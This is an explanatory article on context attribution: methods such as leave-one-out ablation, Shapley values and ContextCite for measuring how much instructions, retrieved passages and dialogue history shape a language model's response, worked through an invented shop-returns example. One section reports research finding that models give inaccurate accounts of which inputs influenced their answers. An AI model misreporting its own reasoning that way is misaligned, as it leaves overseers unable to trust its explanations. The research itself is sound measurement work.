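# How much each part of a prompt influences a language model's response: measuring and reading the shares of instructions, retrieved knowledge and dialogue history

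## What it means to divide a response among the parts of a prompt

Context attribution measures how much each part of a language model's prompt contributed to a particular response. A language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text it continues. In a customer-service assistant, the prompt usually contains the operator's instructions, passages retrieved from a document collection, and the conversation so far, along with the customer's question. Any of these may have shaped the answer, and it is seldom clear from the answer which ones did. Researchers therefore divide the prompt into segments and give each segment a single score for its influence.

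### How a prompt is put together

*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt as the output of an assembly function, which formats several components and joins them end to end. It lists six components: instructions, external knowledge, definitions of tools the model may call, memory of earlier interactions, the current state of the user or the surrounding system, and the user's immediate request. Many applications use only some of them. External knowledge often arrives through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The state may be only a state line, a short field that records the topic or the stage of the conversation, such as "topic: returns".

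Chat software stores most of this as a list of messages, each with a role. The usual roles are "system" for instructions on how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that a template converts the messages into one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, before the model receives them. Control tokens mark where messages begin or end and who wrote them. These markers can differ even between models built from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. For many models, the template also adds a marker at the end that opens the assistant's reply. Without it, a model may continue writing the user's message.

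The parts of a prompt that an investigator wants to score separately may not be in separate messages. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), a study of how models attach citations, used a prompt whose system message held two lines of dates and four rules about citing. The user message held a retrieved document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and directly below it a question asking for the capital of Uganda. Both were under the same role marker, so scoring the document alone requires dividing the user message.

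### From probabilities to shares

At each step a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, in view of all the tokens before it. Software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response Y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, given a prompt C, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(Y | C) = P(y₁ | C) × P(y₂ | C, y₁) × … × P(y_T | C, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

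A product of several hundred numbers below one is extremely small, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log P(Y | C) = log P(y₁ | C) + log P(y₂ | C, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | C, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

This log-probability measures how strongly a prompt favors a response. The response can be one the model wrote earlier. In that case, the investigator gives the model the prompt and the finished response together and reads off the probability of each response token, without generating new text. The words under study, called the target, can be the whole response or a single statement in it. Because the target stays fixed, any change in its log-probability comes from a change in the prompt.

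Ablation removes a segment of the prompt or replaces it with something else. For example, suppose that with the full prompt, the model gives the three tokens of a target probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36, and its natural logarithm is −1.02. If removing one segment lowers the second probability to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the product falls to 0.072 and its logarithm to −2.63. The log-probability has fallen by 1.61, which means that the segment made the target five times as probable. The entire effect is on one token, which can easily happen when a segment supplies a name or a number and the rest of the sentence is routine.

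An attribution score is the number a method gives a segment for its influence on the target. The fall of 1.61 is the simplest kind. Other methods remove many combinations of segments or measure quantities inside the model. A segment's share is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

Shares are convenient, but it is easy to read too much into them. Scores of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%, and so do scores of 0.03 and 0.01. A score of 3 means the segment made the target about twenty times as probable, whereas a score of 0.03 means it raised the probability by 3%. With the smaller scores, neither segment mattered much. A segment that makes the target less probable gets a negative score. Scores of 3, 2 and −1 give shares of 75%, 50% and −25%, which can't be read as parts of a whole. Shares also cover only the segments that the investigator scored. A question that stays in every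 version of the prompt gets no share, and neither does in-weight knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can state without finding it in the prompt.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

The word "attribution" has two meanings in this literature, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named corroborative and contributive in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies text that supports a statement, whether or not the model used it. The text may contain the same words, the statement may be a valid paraphrase of it, or the statement may follow from it. Contributive attribution identifies the text that caused the model to produce the statement. The paper formally defines contributive attribution only for training data, by comparing a model with one trained without the document in question.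 For text in the prompt, an appendix proposes a comparison that needs much less computation, between the model's output and what it would have been without that text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) is among the later works that apply the contributive sense to segments of a prompt.

A model can misread a passage and draw from it a claim that the passage does not support. Suppose a passage states that customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery, and the model writes that the shop delivers within 30 days. No part of the prompt supports this claim, so a search for supporting text finds nothing. But the claim came from the passage, and removing the passage would probably make the model much less likely to write it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for scoring parts of a prompt by ablation, uses a case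 of this kind to argue for contributive scores, because an investigator can use them to find the sentence that the model misread. A high contributive score therefore does not show that the statement is true.

Conversely, a document can support an answer without having caused it. Van Dort and Heuss imagine a medical system that answers a question about drug interactions from what the model learned in training, then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation can be moved from one passage to another. They had a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer questions from five passages and cite one passage per sentence. Then they copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. The citation moved to the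 altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. A citation that can be moved by adding four words to another passage is poor evidence of where an answer came from. However, the experiment does not measure what the answers depended on, since that would have required removing the passages.

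A contributive score applies only to one model and one prompt, because a different segment of the same prompt may have led another model to write the same words. The text that supports a statement, by contrast, is the same whichever model wrote the statement.

Contributive attribution doesn't specify what counts as a change in the output. A fall in log-probability shows that one exact wording has become less likely, but not whether the meaning has changed. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that states the diameter of the Moon as "3,475 kilometers". If the model answers "3,475,000 meters" once a source is removed, the claim is the same, although the original wording has become less likely. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim has changed. Their alternative is to let the model write a new answer and compare the meanings. This is closer to what a reader cares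 about, but it requires a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and the result is coarser, often only yes or no.

Van Dort and Heuss raise a deeper objection. They call a citation faithful only if the model's internal computation used the document, and they hold that inputs and outputs alone cannot establish this, because a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory. The objection is decisive against merely reading the response. Ablation does better because it varies the input and measures how the response's probability changes, but it establishes only whether the response depends on the segment. A model might process a segment in detail even though it would have given the same answer without it.

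### Why the model's own account is not enough

An easier method would be to ask the model which part of the prompt it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, checked such statements against a removal test. They gave models questions with a user's suggested answer and told them to end each reply by naming the information the answer depended on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but in at most one of four attempts without it.

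Nine of eleven frontier models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, did so in 71% and 55% of cases, but they also credited 65% and 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions. A model that always or never gives credit scores 0.50, and the best of the eleven reached 0.66. Training raised the score of one open model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86, but the training labels came from the removal test, so the better self-reports still depend on ablation.

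Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found similar limits across a wider set of questions, including which component of a prompt would most affect the output if removed. In one case, a short misleading insertion in a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Asked beforehand whether the insertion would change their answer, both models answered no. Zeng and colleagues advise treating self-reports as hints to check against measured behavior.

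### Who needs a breakdown

Engineers who build retrieval systems need to divide a response this way to locate faults. When an assistant gives a wrong answer, the search step may have fetched the wrong passage, or it may have fetched the right one and the model didn't use it. These faults need different repairs. A correct answer can also mislead. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that text that fully agrees with a retrieved document may come entirely from the model's memory. Such a system appears to work until the document changes and the model keeps answering from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using attribution while a system runs, either to detect ignored evidence and trigger a second search, or to show chatbot users whether a reply rests on retrieved text or on the model's prior knowledge.

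People who write instructions have a related problem, because a model can stop following a standing instruction as a conversation grows. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an opening instruction to begin every response with the letter r and stay under 200 words, which a model with the full history in its prompt stops following as turns accumulate. It is easy to see when a response breaks such a rule, but for a subtler instruction, on tone or on what to leave out, measurement can help show whether the instruction has any effect.

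Auditors of dialogue systems may want to know whether a reply rested on the operator's current policy, something the user claimed, or a wrong earlier reply. Work on explaining dialogue responses by their input predates today's chat models. In *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021) introduced LERG, a method that perturbs the input message and measures how the probability of a fixed human reply changes. They tested it on two small models trained on everyday conversations. People who saw only the top-scoring fifth of a message picked the true reply from four candidates 56% of the time, compared with 36% when the words shown were random.

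### A running example

The following case is invented, as are all the numbers attached to it here and later. A customer asks an online shop's assistant whether they can return headphones that they bought 20 days ago. Besides the question, the prompt has three segments:

| Segment | Length in tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 120 | Answer in two formal sentences and cite the returns policy |
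| Retrieved passage | 600 | The returns policy, with a 30-day limit |
| Dialogue history | 1,500 | Earlier turns, including one in which the assistant quoted the 30-day rule |

The assistant replies, "Our returns policy allows returns within 30 days of purchase. You bought the headphones 20 days ago, so you can still return them."

The question receives no score, although it is the obvious origin of "20 days", because it stays in the prompt throughout to give the model something to answer. The three scored segments total 2,220 tokens. The history makes up 68% of that length, the passage 27% and the instructions 5%, but these percentages don't measure influence. The instructions probably contributed to the formal tone and the mention of the policy, but earlier replies in the same style could also have encouraged both.

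The "30 days" is harder to assign because the rule appears in both the passage and the history, a situation known as redundancy. If the investigator removes only one of them, the model can still take the figure from the other, so the probability of "30 days" may barely fall, even if removing both would lower it sharply.

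## Setting up the measurement: the segments, the words to explain and the replacement text

Before computing any score, an investigator has to decide how to divide the prompt into segments, which words of the response to explain, and what to put in place of a removed segment. Each decision changes what the scores measure, so two measurements of the same response can disagree without either being wrong.

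### Where to cut the prompt

Splitting the prompt by role is easiest, because the messages already carry role labels. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing responses in long conversations, adds a fourth role, tool, for the output of programs that the model calls. It treats system and user turns as text from outside and assistant turns as the model's own. Splitting by role separates the user's claims from the model's earlier replies, but it doesn't separate a retrieved passage from a question in the same message.

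Splitting the prompt by document shows which search result mattered. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), which studies research ideas that models generate from retrieved papers, removes one paper at a time. Splitting by paragraph suits long instructions, where each paragraph often holds a separate rule. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) scores each of the 12 paragraphs of a system prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly split by sentence, which is precise enough to find the one line that a model misread.

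Single words are often too small to score separately. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe tools for scoring parts of a prompt, using an example sentence about a man named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Changing only "Palm" produces a city that doesn't exist, so they recommend scoring the city's whole name as one unit and grouping related details, such as a city and its state.

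Dividing a prompt into more segments also takes more computation. Three segments can be present or absent in eight combinations, whereas 30 sentences have more than a billion. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses sentences as a compromise, because paragraphs can hide which part of the text mattered. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts with large units and moves to smaller ones, which avoids scoring every sentence of a long prompt.

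A prompt can also be divided by what each part of the text does. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated constraints such as "not allowed to use any commas" from the task description, although both were in the same user message. For most practical purposes, the best segments are those that somebody could rewrite or remove. The shop can change its instructions, its search results or the amount of history it keeps, so those three segments are a sensible start. The investigator should choose the segments before seeing any scores, because dividing a segment more finely can change the shares.

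### Why the role markers should stay

The markers that identify who wrote a message can change a model's behavior even when the text is identical. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning. They repeated the same text in a user message, a tool response or a block of system memory, and told the model to check its work. When the claim had one of these outside roles, models explicitly rejected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

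A further test on Qwen2.5-72B separated the effect of the role from that of the visible boundary around the claim. The model rejected 17% of the wrong claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning, 40% when a tag without a role enclosed a second copy, and 70% when the copy was in system memory. Each figure rests on only 30 arithmetic problems, and the researchers counted explicit rejections, not correct final answers. Still, the gap between 40% and 70% is too large to treat role markers as just formatting. Removing a message together with its markers therefore produces a score that mixes the effects of the text and the role.

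Chat templates cause a second difficulty because some of them add text. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces the templates of several models. Qwen2.5's includes a default system message that identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud, and Llama 3.1's adds the model's knowledge cutoff date and today's date. An investigator who deletes the shop's instructions and then applies the Qwen2.5 template may therefore be comparing those instructions with Alibaba's default message rather than with no text. Some templates also restrict the order of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints one that requires user and assistant messages to alternate, so removing a single earlier message breaks the format.

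A safer procedure is to apply the template once, to the full prompt, and then change only the text between the markers. Deleting that text can leave an empty message, which is itself unusual and is one reason to consider replacement text.

### Which words to explain

The words in a response can have different causes, which complicates the obvious choice of explaining the whole response at once. In the returns example, "30 days" states a fact from the policy, while most of the other words reflect the formal style that the instructions require.

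Suppose that each word and punctuation mark in the reply is one token, which makes 26 tokens, two of them in "30 days". Because the 30-day rule appears in both the passage and the history, the investigator removes those two segments together and compares the result with removing the instructions. The falls in log-probability are:

| Removed from the prompt | "30 days" (2 tokens) | Other words (24 tokens) | Whole reply |
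|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Passage and history | 2.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

Without the instructions, the other 24 tokens lose an average of 0.15, which makes each about 14% less probable. These losses add up to more than the loss on "30 days", which becomes twelve times less probable without the passage and history. The instructions therefore rank first in the whole-reply column, although they barely affected the figure the customer needs. Averaging over tokens, as *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* does, would not change this ranking, because it divides both totals by 26.

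Effects on different words can also cancel out when added together. Miglani and colleagues scored how the details about Dave affected a model's prediction that his interests were "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Living in Palm Coast raised the score for golf by 1.08 but lowered hiking by 0.88 and cooking by 0.27. The total is about −0.07, so the city would seem hardly to matter if the three hobbies were scored only as a group.

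The remedy is to score a statement, meaning any unbroken run of words in the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this by giving the model all the response words before the statement and measuring only the probability of the statement itself. If the statement runs from token i to token j, and C₋ₖ is the prompt without segment k, the segment's score is:

score of k = log P(yᵢ, …, yⱼ | C, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log P(yᵢ, …, yⱼ | C₋ₖ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

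The earlier words y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ are the same in both terms, even if the model would not have written them without the segment. For "30 days", the model receives "Our returns policy allows returns within" in both cases, so the score measures only what the segment adds at that point. The score therefore misses any influence the segment has on later words through earlier ones. When the model reaches "you can still return them", the reply already contains "30 days" and "20 days ago", so the conclusion stays probable without the policy, even though the policy influenced it through those earlier words.

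Log-probabilities add up, so the scores of separate statements sum to the score of the whole response. This lets an investigator score every token once and group the results later. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* groups tokens into the motivation, core idea, approach and validation of each research idea. At each position it compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, so it also detects changes in the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose. *LAQuer* (2025) lets readers select the words they want to trace, and treats the size of that selection and the size of the source passages as separate choices.

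### Contrasts and correct answers

Even a score for one word can combine several reasons why the model predicted it. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of a model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A standard method usually marks "from" as the most influential word, because the verb after it has to end in "-ing", but that doesn't explain why the model predicted this particular verb. When the researchers asked why it predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the influential word was "dog", and when they compared "barking" with "walking", it was "stop".

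Their contrastive version of ablation measures how far a segment favors one answer, a, over an alternative, b. In terms of log-probability:

contrastive score of k = [log P(a | C) − log P(a | C₋ₖ)] − [log P(b | C) − log P(b | C₋ₖ)]

Suppose removing a segment halves the probabilities of both "30" and "14" in the shop's reply, from 0.90 to 0.45 and from 0.02 to 0.01. The ordinary score for "30" is 0.69, but the contrastive score is zero. The segment made the model more likely to give a number of days, but it didn't change how likely "30" was relative to "14".

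Yin and Neubig tested the idea on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two early language models, using sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar. Contrastive scores identified that word better than ordinary scores, which were not always better than random numbers. The contrastive scores helped people less. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, and they were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% with ordinary ablation scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones.

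A contrast needs a suitable alternative, and real errors often lack one. Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which a model's answer went wrong and a replacement that would lead to a correct answer. They found a clean pair for 41% of failures on a set of mathematics problems, but for only 17% to 21% on tests of instruction following, coding and tool use. Contrasts work best when the investigator already knows the competing answer, such as a 14-day limit from an outdated policy.

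The target can also be an answer that the model didn't give. If the assistant had wrongly replied "14 days", scores for those words would help find the source of the error, while scores for "30 days" would show which segments favored the right answer. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) uses correct answers this way to improve prompts. It drops one unit of the prompt at a time, measures how much the model's loss on the correct answer rises (a higher loss means the model assigns the answer a lower probability), and averages the rise over examples that the model got wrong. This average describes how the unit affects performance on the task and can't explain an individual response.

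Using the correct answer as the words to explain can show that a segment does harm. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four sample movie reviews with their labels, followed by a favorable review to classify. All four samples made the correct label, "Positive", less probable.

### What stands in for a removed segment

To say that a segment mattered is to compare the prompt with another prompt that lacks it, and there are several ways to write that other prompt. For the returns policy, the main options are:

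| In place of the passage | What the score compares |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The policy with a shorter prompt that has no policy |
| A note that a passage is missing | The policy with a visible gap |
| 600 tokens of neutral text | The policy with uninformative text of the same length |
| A policy with a 14-day limit | The policy with one that gives a different answer |

Deletion is the simplest option. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it, but they call it a design choice and mention placeholders as an alternative. It works well when the remaining prompt is one that could occur in practice. Without its history, the shop's prompt looks like the start of a new conversation. Without the passage, though, the instructions still tell the model to cite a returns policy that is no longer there, and a model that has seen few such prompts in training may react to the oddity as well as to the missing information.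 Deleting words inside a sentence is even riskier. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) warns that it often breaks the grammar and makes the output erratic.

Researchers call the resulting distortion missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe an image classifier that correctly found a brain tumor in a scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They found that the bias tends to grow with the fraction of the input removed. Their experiments included a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answering medical questions in which a meaningless string replaced some of the words. Long segments are therefore the most affected, unless the remaining text is a natural prompt. Their correction adjusts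 the model's outputs, but it was designed for classifiers with a fixed set of answers, so it is hard to apply to free text.

A placeholder marks where text was removed but also gives the model new information. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify what is missing from a text. Marking each gap with "missing line" improved performance by 41.9% on average. If such a note replaces the policy, the model may apologize or ask for the document, which it might not do if the policy were simply deleted.

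Replacing a segment with neutral text of equal length keeps everything after it in the same position, which matters when the segment is a 1,500-token history. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a study of token-level scores, uses padding tokens, which normally just make inputs equal in length. It avoids the special tokens that mark the start or end of a text because these can become attention sinks, positions that draw a model's attention regardless of their content. But a long run of padding isn't natural text either. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* instead has a second model, GPT-4o mini, write replacements that fit the sentence but carry little meaning, so that the score reflects meaning more than grammar.

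Replacing a segment with a plausible alternative produces the most natural prompt and tests the narrowest question. If a 14-day policy replaces the 30-day one, "30 days" becomes less probable both because the original evidence is gone and because the new text supports another answer. In the returns example, the history would still quote 30 days, so the score would also depend partly on how the model handles the contradiction. Changing both places would remove the contradiction, but the score would then measure the two segments together.

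No replacement is neutral for every purpose. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for replacements that resemble a model's training data, and these are a good default. It is better to delete the policy and change the instructions to match when testing whether the assistant needs the policy at all. To test whether the assistant would follow a new policy, the investigator should supply one. If two reasonable replacements rank the segments differently, the report should give both results.

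### Templates and baselines in Captum

Captum, the open-source library that Miglani and colleagues describe, requires the user to make most of these choices explicitly. The user writes a template with slots, supplies the original text for each slot, and can supply a baseline that replaces this text when the slot is switched off. Captum's *Utilities* gives the template "{} feels {} right now", with the values "He" and "depressed" and the baselines "It" and "neutral". Switching off only the first slot gives "It feels depressed right now".

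If the user sets no baseline, Captum inserts an empty string, which deletes the segment and, in the sentence about Dave, removes the subject. Captum's tutorial therefore replaces Dave with Sarah and Palm Coast with Seattle. The score for Palm Coast then measures its effect relative to Seattle, and a different city could give a different score. The user can reduce the dependence on one comparison by listing several baselines and averaging over random draws from them. A setting called a mask switches linked slots together, so that "Palm Coast, FL" becomes "Seattle, WA" and never "Seattle, FL".

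For the returns example, the template would have slots for the instructions, passage and history, and fixed text for the question, headings and role markers. The user has to write the role markers into the template because Captum tokenizes the completed text without applying a chat template. An empty passage slot would leave a heading such as "Returns policy:" with nothing below it. To prevent this, the user can replace the template with a small function that builds the prompt and omits the heading when the slot is empty. The tutorial does the same for a line that introduces sample reviews.

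### Settings to fix and report

Scores are comparable only if the same model produced them under the same conditions. Providers update models under the same product name, so the name alone doesn't identify the model. Tan and colleagues note that running a model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can shift its logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities, by up to about 0.5. They therefore study only errors where the gap between the two competing tokens exceeds 1. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, scoring a response one token at a time can also give slightly different logits from scoring it in a single pass. Such differences could easily be as large as a score of 0.1, like that of the instructions for "30 days".

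The investigator should also save the exact prompt the template produces, including any default message or date it adds, and the text of every replacement.

Decoding, the rule by which software picks each token, determines which response becomes the target. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which makes a response easier to reproduce. Random sampling can produce several responses from the same prompt, each with its own scores, so the saved record must include the exact tokens of the response being studied. If the user supplies no target, Captum generates one greedily and stops after 25 tokens, which would cut the final period from the assistant's 26-token reply.

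Finally, a report should state whether the model being scored wrote the response. Captum accepts any target text, so an investigator without access to a commercial model's probabilities may score its reply with an open model instead. Those scores measure how the prompt affects the open model's probability of the words, and different segments may have influenced the commercial model. Scoring another model's words can still be useful for comparing models. Tan and colleagues took errors made by a small Qwen3 model and scored the same tokens with larger ones to see whether the larger models gave more weight to the instructions.

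## Measuring influence by removing segments

When an investigator removes a segment, the drop in the target's log-probability depends on which other segments remain in the prompt, as with the repeated 30-day rule in the returns example. Researchers use three basic scores that handle this dependence differently.

All three build on the same quantity. Let S be any selection of segments, and let v(S) be the gain in the log-probability of the target Y when the prompt contains the question and S, compared with the question alone:

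v(S) = log P(Y | question, S) − log P(Y | question)

### Three scores and the runs they need

The leave-one-out score is the simple removal score used so far, with one segment missing and all the others in place:

leave-one-out score of k = v(all segments) − v(all segments except k)

Measuring the influence of n segments by removing them one at a time takes n + 1 runs of the model, one with the full prompt and one for each segment left out. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) explains this and presents ways to reduce the computation needed.

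The segment-alone score is the gain from adding one segment to a prompt that has only the question:

segment-alone score of k = v(k)

Scoring each segment alone with the question also takes n + 1 runs, including the one with only the question. In *TracLLM*, a method for tracing responses to long prompts, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) give an example where this score fails. A user asks whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither passage alone makes the answer "Alice" much more likely, so both get low scores, even though the model needs both. The leave-one-out score instead fails when segments are redundant, for example when two passages give the same release date for a television series.

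The Shapley value avoids both failures by considering every combination. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. Imagine adding the segments one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each one raises the log-probability when it joins. A segment's Shapley value is the average of these increases. The order affects only the calculation, since each segment keeps its usual position in the prompt. The formula is:

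Shapley value of k = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with k) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every selection S that does not contain k, and |S| is the number of segments in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the segments in S come before k. With three segments, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/3 when S contains both of the others, and 1/6 when S contains just one of them.

An exact calculation needs the gain for every combination of segments, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n segments. Three segments take 8 runs and four take 16, so an investigator who scores only the main parts of a prompt can run every combination instead of approximating. The same runs also supply the other two scores.

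### The returns example worked through

The table gives the gains for the assistant's whole reply. Its figures are invented and separate from those in the earlier table. They are larger so that the arithmetic comes out in whole numbers.

| Segments added to the question | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Instructions (I) | 10 |
| Passage (K) | 24 |
| History (H) | 20 |
| I and K | 38 |
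| I and H | 32 |
| K and H | 26 |
| I, K and H | 42 |

The leave-one-out scores are 42 − 26 = 16 for the instructions, 42 − 32 = 10 for the passage and 42 − 38 = 4 for the history. The segment-alone scores are already in the table: 10, 24 and 20. For the Shapley values, the investigator lists the six possible orders and records what each segment adds when it joins:

| Order of joining | Instructions | Passage | History |
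|---|---|---|---|
| I, K, H | 10 | 28 | 4 |
| I, H, K | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| K, I, H | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| K, H, I | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| H, I, K | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| H, K, I | 16 | 6 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13 | 17 | 12 |

Every row adds up to 42, so the averages do too. The other two scores have no such property, and their sums differ from the total gain:

| Score | Instructions | Passage | History | Sum |
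|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 16 (53%) | 10 (33%) | 4 (13%) | 30 |
| Shapley value | 13 (31%) | 17 (40%) | 12 (29%) | 42 |
| Segment alone | 10 (19%) | 24 (44%) | 20 (37%) | 54 |

The instructions have the largest share by leave-one-out and the smallest by segment-alone, although all the numbers come from the same eight runs.

### Redundancy and interaction

The differences come from interactions between segments. The interaction between two segments is the gain from both together minus the sum of their separate gains. For the passage and the history, it is 26 − 24 − 20 = −18. Both contain the 30-day rule, so whichever is added second adds much less than it would alone.

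The instructions and the passage have a positive interaction, 38 − 10 − 24 = 4. The instructions tell the model to cite the returns policy, which is easier when the policy is in the prompt. The model is also more likely to include the policy in its reply when it is told to cite it. The interaction between the instructions and the history is also positive, 32 − 10 − 20 = 2.

In this example, the separate gains and the pairwise interactions add up to the total: 10 + 24 + 20 − 18 + 4 + 2 = 42. The three scores differ only in how they treat the interactions. The segment-alone score excludes them, so the passage scores 24. Leave-one-out counts both of the passage's interactions in full, 24 − 18 + 4 = 10, and the Shapley value counts half of each, 24 − 9 + 2 = 17. Leave-one-out subtracts the overlap of 18 twice, once from the passage and once from the history, so its scores add up to less than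 42.

A simpler case shows what the Shapley value conceals. Suppose two passages together raise some measure of the response from 0 to 1. In one version the model needs both, as with the three heights, and in the other either is enough, as with the release date. The scores of the two passages are:

| Score | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Segment alone | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
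| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley value divides the credit sensibly in both cases but doesn't show which one applies. Anyone deciding whether to delete a passage needs to know, because deleting one destroys the answer in the first case and has no effect in the second.

The best score therefore depends on the decision. If the shop wants to know how much it would lose by dropping only the history, the answer is the leave-one-out score of 4. The history's Shapley value of 12 would overstate the loss. If the shop might drop both the history and the passage, it can look up that combination directly. The loss is 42 − 10 = 32, much more than the 14 it would get by adding their leave-one-out scores. The Shapley value is the natural choice for shares because only its scores always add up to the total gain. With so few segments, a report can print all eight gains next to the shares.

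Two segments can have a negative interaction even if they contain different information. A probability can't exceed 1, so once one segment has made the target nearly certain, the other can add very little. The investigator has to read both segments to find out whether they overlap.

The shares also depend on whether the scores use probabilities or log-probabilities. Wang and colleagues define all three scores with probabilities. In the returns example, removing the history divides the reply's probability by about 55, removing the passage divides it by about 22,000, and removing the instructions divides it by nearly nine million. These are drops of 98%, 99.995% and almost exactly 100%, so on the probability scale each segment would get a leave-one-out share of about a third. Probabilities can work well for a short answer, but for a long reply they make very different effects look the same.

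### Estimating many scores from random removals

Running every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of segments, n, grows. Investigators therefore usually estimate Shapley values from a few random orders, each of which takes about n runs. Estimates from few orders can be poor. In the example, a single order could give the passage a score anywhere from 6 to 28, depending on the order drawn.

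ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead fits a simple formula that predicts how the target's probability changes when segments are missing. It has four steps:

1. Create a set of shortened prompts by keeping or removing each segment at random, with equal probability.
2. Run the model on each shortened prompt and record the probability p of the original target.
3. Convert each p to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
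4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the segments present, and use its weights as the scores.

Converting probabilities to logits makes them easier to fit with a linear formula, which can predict any number. Logits can also take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. The logit also spreads out differences between probabilities close to 1. When p falls from 0.99 to 0.90, its logarithm falls by only 0.10 but its logit falls by 2.40. For a very improbable target, such as the exact wording of a long reply, the logit and the log probability are nearly the same.

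With d segments, the formula is:

predicted logit = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d

Here each x is 1 if the segment is present and 0 if it is missing, b is a constant, and each w is a segment's score. An ordinary fit would need at least as many runs as there are unknown weights. ContextCite needs fewer because it uses LASSO, which is regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero and keeps those that improve the predictions most.

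This works when only a few segments matter. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 shortened prompts were enough for a good fit. Two sentences accounted for most of the response. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the results, the points formed four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing those two sentences. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, as a linear formula assumes.

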